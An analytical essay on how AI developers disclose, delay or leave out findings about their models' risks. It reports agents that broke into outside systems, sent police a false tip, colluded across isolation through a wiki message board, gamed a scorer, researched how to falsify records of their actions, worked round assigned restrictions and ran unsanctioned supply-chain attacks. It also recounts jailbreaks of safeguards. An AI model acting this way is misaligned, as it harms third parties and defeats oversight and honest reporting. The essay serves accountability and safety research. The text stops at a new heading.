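Anthropic's disclosure about the unfiltered contractor chats gave readers good reason to believe that finding. But the company decided separately whether to disclose every other problem it knew of, and readers can't tell from this disclosure what it decided.

Selective disclosure means publishing some findings and withholding or delaying others according to how they affect the publisher. A company that does this can still produce a long list of true admissions. Suppose it knows of ten problems. Publishing the mildest would cost it $1 million, the next $2 million, and so on up to $10 million. The company will lose up to $6 million on any one admission to protect its reputation for honesty, so it publishes six problems, at an average cost of $3.5 million, and withholds four that would have cost an average of $8.5 million. Readers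 who assume that the withheld problems resemble the published ones will underestimate them. Problems that could drive away a company's largest customers are often serious, although cost to the company is not the same as danger to the public.

Outsiders can't inspect what a company withholds. They can, however, look at findings that came out late or that somebody else published first.

### Incidents that came out late

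In each incident below, AI models used external computer systems in ways their developers had not intended. All dates are in 2026, and "unclear" means the accounts discussed here do not establish the date.

| Incident | Event | Discovery by the developer | Notice to government | Publication | First to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models gained access to three organisations' systems during cyber tests | From April | July 23 | Unclear | July 30 | Anthropic |
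| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 did the same to another organisation | January | August | Unclear | September 9 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents turned a German wiki into a message board | Earlier in the year | Unclear | Unclear | By September 7 | Outside researchers |
| An OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer | June | Unclear | September 10 | By late September | Transluce, according to the Los Angeles Times |
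| Agents, apparently OpenAI's, tried to hack a US Department of Education website | June 17 | Unclear | September 25, from Transluce | September 25 | Transluce |
| OpenAI agents used Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Census Bureau data in unintended ways | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | September 25 | OpenAI, after an alert from Transluce |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip about a murder | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 | Philadelphia police |
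| Claude models misused other government websites | Unclear | Late September | October 8 or 9 | October 9 | Anthropic |

The false murder tip is the most fully documented case. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its cheaper models, to perform example tasks on random web pages. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model submitted a tip containing a claim to remember seeing someone who matched the description. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that the tip went to spam and never reached the unit that vets such information. Anthropic told the police it would publish a report on October 9, and the police published their own account first.

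The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* quotes a police statement that called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. But most of the delay was in detection. Anthropic learned of the incident 72 days after the tip and notified the police nine days later.

Slow reporting gives an official reason to doubt a company's willingness to speak, while slow detection casts doubt on any claim that the company has found everything, however honest its staff are. In Philadelphia, Anthropic's record was worse on detection than on reporting.

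Anthropic handled the break-ins during its cyber tests similarly. It began reviewing the test transcripts on July 23, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and published its findings a week later. But the earliest of the three incidents it reported dated from April, and according to Engadget, Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI admitted that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Without OpenAI's admission, the break-ins might have gone unnoticed for longer.

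Anthropic's first search also missed a case. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while gathering material for METR, it found more transcripts with internet access, and among them a break-in from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

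In September, Anthropic said that a search of 481 million transcripts had found no other incidents as serious as breaking into another organisation's systems. A month later, it reported the false tip and the misuse of other government websites. This did not contradict the September statement, because the company considers the newer cases significantly less severe. But someone who read that statement might reasonably have thought there was little left to report.

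OpenAI chose similar wording after outside researchers found that its agents had used a German wiki to pass messages to each other and cheat on tests. According to a report carried by Euronext, the company said its review had so far "not identified other activity matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face". The Hugging Face incident was one of the most serious AI incidents of the year, so the statement could be true even if the review had found a lot of less serious activity. By then, researchers had found several more sites where the same agents appeared to have left messages.

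The wiki case looks more like deliberate silence than the Philadelphia case does. The report carried by Euronext says OpenAI kept the incident secret while it dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack, and did not directly explain why. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) says the silence lasted weeks, while the Euronext report says months. OpenAI may have wanted to finish investigating first. But a second embarrassing story that summer would also have been unusually damaging, and a company that discloses selectively would withhold a finding at such a time.

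The Australian case is harder to judge. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal without permission in June and got around its access limits, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*. OpenAI notified the Australian authorities on September 10 and said it had found no sign that the agent reached patients' records. Unless OpenAI establishes when it discovered the intrusion, nobody can tell how much of the three-month delay was due to slow detection and how much to slow reporting.

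Google confirmed breaches involving its Gemini models only after the Wall Street Journal reported them.

News reports differ on how the access to U.S. government websites by OpenAI's agents came to light. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026), an Associated Press report, presents the news as a disclosure by OpenAI, part of its continuing review of its models. Exame's *Agentes da OpenAI acessaram sites do governo dos EUA sem autorização* (2026), which draws on the New York Times, reports that researchers at Transluce spotted the unusual activity and alerted the company. Both accounts may be accurate, because a company can receive an alert during its own review. But a reader who saw only the AP report would give OpenAI more credit for volunteering the information than it probably earned.

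Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* shows that the cases also differed in seriousness. OpenAI said its agents had read only public information on the SEC's websites. The Census Bureau data was also public, but agents reached it with a developer's credentials they had found online. At the Department of Education, the agents attempted a crude hack that failed. OpenAI was still investigating that attempt when it disclosed the other two cases.

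*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) dates the Education Department attempt to June 17. Transluce and its partners informed the department on September 25, 100 days later. The department had noticed no effect on its services, so it might never have heard about the attempt without the researchers.

### The complaint that Anthropic was "hiding the ball"

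Some officials believe Anthropic deliberately withheld from them what it disclosed in October. "They were hiding the ball," one told Axios. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that Dario Amodei attended a gathering with President Trump in late September but did not mention incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told US officials about the incidents on October 8 and published its report the next day.

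Anthropic replied that it briefed the White House and the affected agencies once it had finished reviewing the incidents. It also said it was working with the Super Intelligence Force, a new government unit that oversees AI, as the unit developed a process for reporting incidents. Axios reports that AI companies do not find the administration's existing process straightforward.

The dates support part of each side's account. Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip on September 28, so Amodei may have known very little or nothing about it when he met the president. But the company waited at least ten days to tell federal officials. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* quotes a White House statement that Anthropic contacted the Super Intelligence Force on October 9 about incidents it had discovered in late September, which would make the wait eleven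 days. The counts may differ because Anthropic briefed other officials a day before it contacted the unit.

Anthropic's reply doesn't give a very good reason for the wait. A company that speaks only after its review is complete can choose the date, because it decides when the review ends. Anthropic could have sent the affected agencies a short preliminary notice and corrected it later. The agencies had a practical use for one. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four categories of behaviour, including one in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Any organisation with such a flaw would want to know about it before an attacker found it.

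Still, Anthropic notified each agency and published the cases itself, so "hiding the ball" is a fair complaint about slowness but a much weaker one about concealment. According to Curi, regulators also wonder whether OpenAI and Anthropic so often release important news on Friday nights and weekends on purpose or just because they lack experience of Washington.

The October report gives less detail about each case than it would if Anthropic were writing only for the public. It also doesn't name the organisations, because some asked Anthropic not to and because naming them might expose weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but readers have to take Anthropic's word that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". They can check this claim for the murder tip, since the police confirmed that nobody investigated it, but not for an unnamed agency.

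Outsiders can't tell whether a company withheld information for safety or for convenience. Anthropic tries to address this in its risk reports by asking internal and external reviewers to comment on whether its redactions are appropriate. Those reviewers can object to a redacted passage, but they are less likely to notice an incident that was never included in the draft.

### Measuring what developers leave out

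Late disclosures are a biased sample of omissions because they include only the ones that somebody exposed. Researchers have instead compared what companies publish with a list of what they could have covered.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to the largest developers. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published frameworks that describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. The study graded each framework against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries where failures can kill people. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises responsibility for them. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored only 52%.

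Nearly all the companies set no numerical limit on the risk they would accept, named no capability level at which they would pause development, and had no systematic way of looking for risks they had not thought of.

A low score doesn't prove that a company is reckless. The company may do more than it writes down, and other researchers might have chosen different criteria. Some companies, including Anthropic, have since revised their frameworks. But the missing limits make reassuring findings hard to interpret. If a company hasn't said in advance how much risk would be too much, readers told that the risk is "low" can't tell whether any plausible test result would have changed the company's plans.

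Developers may also omit a danger because they never looked for it. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) collected nearly 460,000 model cards, the short documents that accompany models on Hugging Face, and extracted about 3,000 distinct mentions of risk. It compared these with an MIT repository of risks that researchers have described and a database of real incidents. Developers concentrated on technical problems such as bias and safety, while researchers wrote more about effects on society. Both groups paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, which are common among the real incidents.

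Hugging Face hosts models by students and hobbyists as well as companies, so most of these developers probably weren't hiding anything to protect a business. They seem to have written about the problems they were used to thinking about. A frontier developer could do the same on a larger scale if it published everything it learned about biological weapons but never tested how well its model helps people commit fraud. Its admissions would all be sincere but would still give a misleading picture of the model's dangers.

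Legal duties to disclose don't fully solve the problem either. American public companies must describe the main risks to their business in an annual Form 10-K. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 30,000 of these filings from over 7,000 companies. The share of companies that mentioned a risk from AI rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024. They most often mentioned legal and competitive risks. Many of the passages were generic or did not explain in detail what the company was doing about the risk.

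Most of these companies use AI rather than build it, and the form covers risks to the business rather than to the public, so the study provides little evidence about how well developers report dangerous capabilities. It does show that companies can respond to a disclosure rule by adding general language, so a legislator who wants to know about failed safety tests would need to ask for them specifically.

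### Fable 5: believing the danger but not the safeguards

In the earlier example, an admission against the developer's interest raised an official's estimate of the probability of danger from 0.2 to 0.86. A reassurance should change the estimate much less. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer would call its model safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 60% of the time if it were dangerous. In the second case, its tests would have missed the danger or it would have interpreted the results generously. The reassurance would then lower the official's estimate only from 0.2 to about 0.14.

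In June 2026, the US government acted as if it had reasoned in this way about Anthropic, though it probably had other motives too.

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to trusted partners only. They were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had additional safeguards. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that Anthropic had warned that Fable 5 "could be misused to cause serious damage" without them. If a user asked about certain topics in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead. The Indian Express quotes Anthropic as saying that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively, and that they sometimes caught harmless requests but intervened in less than 5% of sessions on average.

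Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat these safeguards. According to the statement, the tests showed the safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any previously released model, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that would unlock a wide range of the model's cyber capabilities.

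Anthropic qualified these claims at the same time, saying it suspected that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks and thought somebody would probably find a universal one eventually. It aimed to make each jailbreak either narrow in its effects or very expensive to produce, and to detect and stop the ones that worked. To help with this, it kept customers' data for 30 days, a policy that customers disliked. Even so, Anthropic concluded that, with the safeguards, Fable 5 was about as risky as models already on the market.

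On June 12, Anthropic received a government export-control order to cut off both models from every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, it disabled the models for all customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advised developers to consider whether they needed ways to determine their users' nationality. According to Chow, no earlier export control had targeted specific AI models. Ten days before the order, Trump had signed an executive order that let developers volunteer their most advanced models for a government security review, ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports.

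The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Amodei refused, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him he was making "a bad decision", according to a Politico report cited in Kahn's *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government* (2026).

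Anthropic complied with the order but raised several objections:

- The letter did not explain the national security concern, and officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak.
- The jailbreak was narrow. In the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, it had exposed a few minor software vulnerabilities that people already knew about.
- Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities without any jailbreak, and defenders used this ability every day.
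- If the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, it would essentially stop all developers from releasing new ones.
- The government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

The objections came from a company that was losing sales, so an official had good reason to look for confirmation elsewhere. More than 100 independent cybersecurity experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They agreed that the jailbreak exposed no capability that other models lacked, and that defenders needed models that could scan code for flaws. Kahn concludes that Anthropic was probably right on the technical question.

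An administration official gave Politico another reason for the order, saying that a company could not tell everyone that its product might destroy the world "and then not expect the government to be involved". The government thus accepted Anthropic's claim that the model was dangerous, but not its claim to have contained it.

Anthropic had said that narrow jailbreaks were possible and that nobody had found a universal one. The government could reasonably treat these two claims differently, but doubting the second, a reassurance, is not evidence against it. The discovery of a narrow jailbreak fits both claims. To show that the safeguards had failed in a way that mattered, the government needed to show that the jailbreak let people do more harm than they could with other available models. Officials could have had this tested in a few days. If they did, they had not shared the results with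 Anthropic when it published its objections.

Politics also makes the episode a poor model of how to weigh evidence. The administration had quarrelled with Anthropic for months over military contracts and state AI laws. Kahn reports that Trump had called Anthropic's staff "leftwing nut jobs" and that a Pentagon official had called Amodei a liar. Officials who already disliked the company may have cited its warnings because the warnings were convenient.

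Anthropic's frank warnings about its models made it easier for the government to justify an order against it. This supports the view that admissions can be informative because they can harm the company that makes them. But if governments quote a company's warnings against it and ignore its evidence about safeguards, other developers may decide to publish fewer warnings.

Anthropic regained access by negotiating and by changing the product. It sent technical staff to Washington, including Logan Graham, who evaluates its models for risks, and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. It also began working with the government and several other companies on a shared way to judge the risk a given jailbreak poses. On June 26, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it would relax the controls on Mythos. On June 30, it lifted the controls on Fable 5, after Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards.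 The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* adds that the company had agreed to security commitments.

Customers began to get Fable 5 back on July 1, after 19 days. MLex reports that the government cleared Mythos 5 for release to organisations in the United States. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the settlement as a "fragile truce". The settlement made Fable 5 worse in some respects. The product would now switch to Opus 4.8 for certain routine tasks, including coding and debugging, according to RANE's *Anthropic to restore access to Fable 5 AI model* (2026).

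The government therefore accepted safeguards that Anthropic had changed under pressure, after rejecting its assurances about the original ones. Customers could see what they had lost, since a weaker model now did some of their work. The benefit to public safety is much less clear. Anthropic had argued that the jailbreak added little danger, and if that is true, blocking it did little to make the public safer.

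### Sponsor bias in medicine

Nobody has yet measured how often AI developers' reassurances turn out to be too optimistic. Medical researchers have studied a similar problem for decades, because drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products.

Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) reviewed this research in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* for Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence. They gathered 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by who had paid for them. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50% of other studies had each result, about 64% of sponsored studies would find that the product worked and 67% would reach a favourable conclusion.

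The sponsored studies were about as good as the others on most standard measures of quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, so sloppy methods did not explain the difference. They were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often, so a reader who checked only a trial's methods would have missed the bias.

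A company can get favourable results honestly through its choice of what to test. A drug maker might compare its product with a weak competitor, or with a poor dose of a strong one. AI developers have at least as much freedom. Suppose a model would fail one kind of safety test half the time, depending on details such as how the testers word their instructions. A developer that tries five independent versions and publishes only the best result can report a pass about 97% of the time. It might do so without intending to deceive anyone, if its researchers sincerely believe that the four versions they dropped were badly designed.

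Companies can also choose what to compare their models with. Anthropic's containment test of Opus 5.5, for example, compared it only with the company's own earlier models. Customers thinking of upgrading may want this comparison, but regulators would probably prefer one against a fixed standard.

The medical evidence is weakest on harms, the question closest to AI safety. Only four of the papers compared how often sponsored and independent studies reported favourable results about harms. Sponsored studies were an estimated 1.37 times as likely to do so, but the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsorship might make reassuring results about side effects much more common or somewhat less common. The firm finding is about whether products work, which is fairly close to an AI developer's claim that its safeguards work. A developer's claim that its model has no dangerous abilities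 resembles a claim about side effects.

Sponsor bias could be larger in AI than in medicine. Many drug trials must appear in a public register before they begin, so others can notice when a company fails to report one. Regulators also examine a drug before it goes on sale. AI developers mostly design their own tests and can change them from one model to the next. Independent researchers often need a developer's permission to study a model before its release or without its safeguards.

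Other differences weaken the comparison with medicine. Unlike most drug companies, AI companies employ people who fear the product, and they may profit from some alarming findings. The comparison therefore applies best to claims that clearly favour the company, such as the claim that a safeguard works.

Even for those claims, the Cochrane figures do not justify ignoring what companies report. A ratio of 1.27 indicates a moderate bias, and doctors who threw out every sponsored trial would lose a lot of sound evidence. The bias can be estimated only because independent researchers have tested many of the same kinds of products. To estimate the bias in AI developers' reports, officials would need enough outside tests to compare with the developers' own.

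## How developers' findings have fared when outsiders checked them

Outsiders have closely checked only a few of AI developers' findings about risk, mostly about hacking, so nobody can yet estimate how biased such findings are, as medical researchers have done for sponsored trials. The individual cases still show which kinds of claims have held up and how much the 
checkers' conclusions depended on what they could see.

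### An espionage campaign that only Anthropic could see

In *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic said it had detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. Researchers questioned how much of the work the AI had done by itself, as Ars Technica reported in *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). Yann LeCun dismissed Anthropic's finding in November 2025 as a bid for regulation.

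Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, told CyberScoop that Anthropic's report had "no indicators of compromise", meaning technical traces of the attackers. He also thought the attackers' techniques were ordinary and that Anthropic had given outsiders little to validate. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reported that other experts disagreed about how autonomous the operation had been.

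Anthropic made several claims, and each needs different evidence. The victims could confirm from their own logs that somebody attacked them. Intelligence agencies might confirm that the attackers worked for China. But the 90% figure depends on how often a person stepped in to direct Claude, and the best evidence for that is Anthropic's own record of the attackers' sessions. Indicators of compromise would have helped defenders, but they would not have shown whether the figure was right.

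The figure also depends on whether analysts count steps or important decisions. A person who picks the targets and approves each stage of an attack performs few of the steps but makes most of the important decisions, so two honest analysts with the same records could disagree about whether the attack was 90% autonomous.

SC Media noted at the time that such claims often take a while to verify, because victims have to finish their own investigations and governments are careful about publicly naming a culprit. The lack of early confirmation was therefore only weak evidence against Anthropic. Outsiders did not show that the company was wrong, but they couldn't confirm the claim that made its report famous.

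### Claude Mythos Preview and its rivals

Outsiders had much better access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. Anthropic gave the model only to a consortium of eleven organisations because of its hacking ability, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. The company claimed that the model was dangerous and that no rival could match it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the first claim on the model itself. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, describes the model as a step up from earlier ones. Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level "capture the flag" challenges, which require breaking into a system to retrieve hidden text. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos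 can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

The simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring. AISI therefore confirmed that the model could take over a poorly defended network, but not that it could do the same to a bank with a competent security team. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* summarised the result as showing that the model could not reliably attack hardened networks on its own.

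In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the newer version completed the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second one in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 on the first simulation is weak evidence of improvement. If the two versions had been equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 37% of the time. The result on the second simulation is better evidence, because no earlier model had completed it.

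Ten attempts also leave a lot of doubt about any single score. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. AISI's result shows that the model can sometimes do the task, but the 30% figure is too uncertain for an official to plan around.

Anthropic's second claim, that it was far ahead of everyone else, was not true about a month later, although it may have been when Anthropic made it. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert tasks in AISI's advanced suite, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 also completed the 32-step simulation in 2 of 10 attempts. The differences between the two models are too small to show which was better.

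Some sceptics argued that Mythos Preview had never been special. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort described how AISLE, an AI security company, took the software flaws that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview and presented them to small, cheap models that anyone can download. The small models recovered much of the same analysis. Fort concluded that the advantage lies in the system that experts build around a model rather than in the model itself.

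However, AISLE had already isolated the relevant code, which made the task much easier than searching a whole program. A commenter in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* also pointed out that the small models had reported a flaw in all 18 tests that contained one, but also in 12 of the 18 tests without one.

These models are therefore only 1.5 times as likely to flag flawed code as harmless code. If one in every 1,000 pieces of a program's code contained a flaw, they would flag that piece along with about 666 harmless ones, and someone would have to check them all. The experiment shows that small models can often recognise a serious flaw when shown the code that contains it, but Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview could find flaws, not just recognise them.

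AISLE later offered better evidence by comparing its complete system with Mythos Preview, using public security advisories and the credit that software maintainers give to whoever reports a flaw. It noted that a group at the University of California, Berkeley ranked it first in the world in three of eight categories. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that AISLE found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, a widely used program. AISLE benefits if customers believe they can do without Mythos, but others awarded these credits. AISLE also acknowledged that Anthropic might have findings that were still secret.

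Outsiders confirmed that Mythos Preview was a capable attacker, at least against weak defences, but cast serious doubt on the claim that it was unique. An official deciding whether to restrict a model needs to know both how capable it is and whether other models match it, because restricting one does little good if attackers can easily get another that is just as capable.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra

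OpenAI first warned about Astra on August 7, before it had finished testing the model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. When it released the model on September 3, it said Astra had reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), such a model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step".

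OpenAI supported the rating with its own tests. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark called ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model may have seen the answers during training, a problem known as contamination. Rather than rely on that score, it built a new benchmark from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

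*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an outside measurement by Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI on the tests. The tests included attacks on real software and hardware in which nobody had planted a flaw. Astra solved 86 of 226 such challenges (38%), while Sol solved 34 (15%).

| Difficulty predicted by Irregular | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
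| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did slightly better on the "hard" challenges than on the "medium" ones, so Irregular's predictions of difficulty were imperfect, but the overall improvement is still clear. Astra also found new flaws in a widely used database, a common browser's JavaScript engine and a mobile device. The browser flaw was less serious than it sounds, because Irregular had turned off one of the browser's main protections, which a real attacker would have had to get around.

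Irregular concluded that attackers could use Astra to do meaningful harm to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This doesn't contradict OpenAI's rating, which refers to "well-protected" systems, because a system can be well protected without being fully hardened. But Irregular's results support the claim of a large increase in ability more firmly than they support the exact threshold.

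OpenAI also claimed that Astra broke restrictions less often than Sol. A simulation described in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* supports this. Astra drew 34 serious flags across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol, although Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials.

On September 28, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. AISI tested a pre-release version without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, so customers would be less likely to see this behaviour.

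Both results can be right. A model can behave better than its predecessor across thousands of ordinary tasks but worse in the few situations where breaking a rule would help it succeed. An average over mostly harmless tasks will obscure the worse behavior. The average may be more useful to a company that wants an assistant for office work, but an official worried about rare, serious attacks should pay more attention to AISI's result.

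OpenAI had already qualified its claim by then. The change log in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that the company revised the section on alignment on September 9, six days after publication. It added that observing no failures did not establish that the model would be reliable in every setting.

### Two accounts of the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's report of its agents' attack on Hugging Face is the most thoroughly examined admission by any AI company. OpenAI (2026) published what it called preliminary findings on July 21, 2026, the day after it concluded that its agents were responsible. It said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and that its own security team had discovered the activity.

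Five weeks later, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published their own account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They confirmed the main admission and found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had shared more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

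OpenAI's first account gave the wrong motive. The agents worked out how to produce the test's answers within hours of making contact, well before they attacked Hugging Face. Their recorded reasoning showed that they were mainly looking for information about the automated scorer, so they could appear to have solved the tasks properly. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had found an answer, so they could have got full marks without attacking anyone.

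The correction makes the behaviour look worse. Stealing answers is a fairly simple way to cheat, but these agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, whenever the agents reasoned about falsifying records, they were trying to fool the scorer, not people. Even so, a company that relies on such records to supervise its models has reason to worry.

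Hugging Face had published its own analysis in July, but it doesn't seem to have corrected the account of the agents' motive. Fortune (2026), reporting on that analysis, still described the agents as looking for answers. Hugging Face was the victim and had no obvious reason to protect OpenAI. It could see what the agents did on its servers, but OpenAI held the record of why they did it. So a checker's independence is not enough if the developer holds the evidence.

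#### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI's statement that its security team discovered the activity was true but incomplete. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published on the same day as the outside investigation, describes several earlier signs:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed agents getting internet access they were not supposed to have.
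- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation, but the staff on call advised that they did not need to stop it.
- On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI fixed the flaw they had used and resumed its cyber tests on July 7.

The break-in at Hugging Face peaked between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI's next alert came on July 19, after Hugging Face had stopped the attack and announced it. According to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

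Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on these warnings. OpenAI conceded that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". This damaging admission deserves more credit than the July statement, which made the security team look alert. It came from OpenAI rather than the outside investigators, who had agreed not to examine how the company investigated the incident.

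#### What the investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers and received about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning. The first set contained only about 285 records, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, so it could have left out agents that had used the message board without leaving such signs.

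OpenAI later supplied a broader set. To check how complete it was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Outsiders have few ways to test for selective disclosure, and this one worked because the investigators could compare two sources of data. They also wrote that their return visits led them to expand and revise their report significantly, so a two-day check would have produced a poorer account.

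Some doubts remain, partly because the investigators couldn't run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. They also had far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%, to analyse it. They warned that Sol had made errors and that they could not rule out that it had misled them. In at least 7% of the records, an agent had falsified what it was doing, although every example they found was small and obvious.

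In its report, OpenAI also said that the safeguards in its products would have detected the attack as unsafe. The outside investigators did not check this claim. The safeguards' effectiveness was outside the scope of their work, and they had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out. Because the two reports appeared together, a reader might easily have assumed that the investigators vouched for OpenAI's.

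Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI also left out the exact instructions it gave its agents. The outside report partly fills this gap by explaining that OpenAI told each agent to use one particular flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. This makes it harder to blame the attack on a careless request, since the agents discussed the restriction at length in their recorded reasoning and looked for ways around it.

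AISI has since unintentionally provided some support for the developers' admissions. During one of its routine cyber tests, AISI found that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack that nobody had authorised. Because AISI has no model to sell and the incident embarrassed it, the incident is good evidence that the companies did not invent such accidents to make their models sound powerful.

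### A dispute over how much AI speeds up research

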